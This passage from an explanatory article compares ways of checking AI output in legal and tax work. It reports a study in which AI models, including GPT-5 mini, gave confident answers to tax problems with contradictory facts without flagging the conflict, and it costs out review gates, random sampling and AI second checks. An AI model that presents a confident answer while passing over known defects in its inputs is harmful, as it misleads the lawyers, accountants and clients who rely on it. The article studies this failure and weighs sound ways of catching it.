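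Lawyers could use independent test results to decide how much to check and which errors to look for. The results can't establish that a particular brief is correct, and they go out of date when the vendor changes the product. A good score also doesn't make the testing laboratory answerable to a client. Agents would be harder to test than tools that only write text, because the laboratory would also have to test what they do with email and filing systems.

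### Asking a model to check

*Solving versus Verifying*, a September 2026 study, found that AI models noticed contradictions in tax problems mainly when asked to look for them. The researchers took 91 short American problems and made 108 versions with contradictory facts. In one, a married couple filed both jointly and separately. The models could decline to answer, but GPT-5 mini ignored the contradiction and gave $6,621, the same figure it gave for the original problem.

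Four of the six models came within a tenth of the right figure on 89 to 97 per cent of the original problems. When the facts conflicted, these four declined to answer at most 15 per cent of the time. In 63 to 76 per cent of cases, they gave the answer to the original problem without indicating that anything was wrong. When the researchers asked the same models, in a separate request, only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions.

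The researchers used this second request as a gate that withheld the answer whenever the model reported a contradiction. For each of the six models, the gate withheld 70 to 83 per cent of answers to the contradictory problems. It also withheld some correct answers to the original problems, which lowered accuracy by 0 to 5.1 percentage points.

If a tax adviser has 1,000 files and 50 contain contradictions, a gate that stops 76 per cent of the contradictions would catch 38. At the worst measured rate, it would also hold back about 48 correct answers. A lawyer or accountant would then review roughly 90 files instead of 1,000, and about 12 contradictory files might still go out with a confident answer. Real contradictions may be harder to spot than those in the study, which were blunt statements a sentence or more apart.

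The models were already good at noticing when a necessary fact was missing. When the researchers removed somebody's income, the four accurate models almost never gave the original answer. This is less reassuring for legal drafting, because an agent can write a complete and persuasive brief without the controlling case, whereas a tax calculation can't go ahead without the income. The researchers also used each model to check its own work, so it could make the same mistake twice. Using a different model might help, although all 11 systems in Litvak's test of AI reviewers missed the same seven errors.

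### How the options compare

| Approach | Cost | Errors it can catch | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer reviews every output | High, and rises with each output | Whatever the lawyer notices | The lawyer who signs |
| A lawyer reviews a random sample | Low per output at high volumes | Frequent errors, but few rare and grave ones | The firm and its responsible lawyers |
| Technology-assisted review with measured recall | Moderate | Shows how many relevant documents are missing, but not which ones | The lawyers who hand over the documents |
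| Fixed rules plus the client's approval | Low per case once built | Wrong facts and breaches of the coded rules | In England, the firm's named solicitors |
| Notices to the user | Almost nothing | None, unless the user checks | Mostly the user |
| Independent testing of the tool | High, but many users can share it | Common weaknesses of the tool, not errors in one document | Whoever uses the tool |
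| A second check by an AI model | Very low | Contradictions and other defects that the model recognises | Whoever uses the tool |

Of these alternatives, only notices leave the user to bear most of the loss. A regulator could combine any of the others with a rule that a named lawyer answers for every output, as the SRA did with Garfield. The lawyer would then have a reason to choose the checks that prevent the most harm for the money. But a lawyer who answers for 10,000 unread letters could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. The arrangement is fairer if the lawyer also controls the budget for checking and can switch the system off.

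Several of the cheaper checks also work well together. A firm that sends 10,000 demand letters a year would need about 1,670 hours of a solicitor's time to review them all at ten minutes each. At £200 an hour, that comes to £33 a letter. Instead, it could have an AI model check every letter and flag 9 per cent for the solicitor, who would also read 300 of the unflagged letters at random. That would take 200 hours of the solicitor's time and cost £4 a letter, which is still more than half of the £7.50 that Garfield charged for one. The random sample would show roughly how often the model fails to flag an error, just as a sample of rejected documents does in technology-assisted review.
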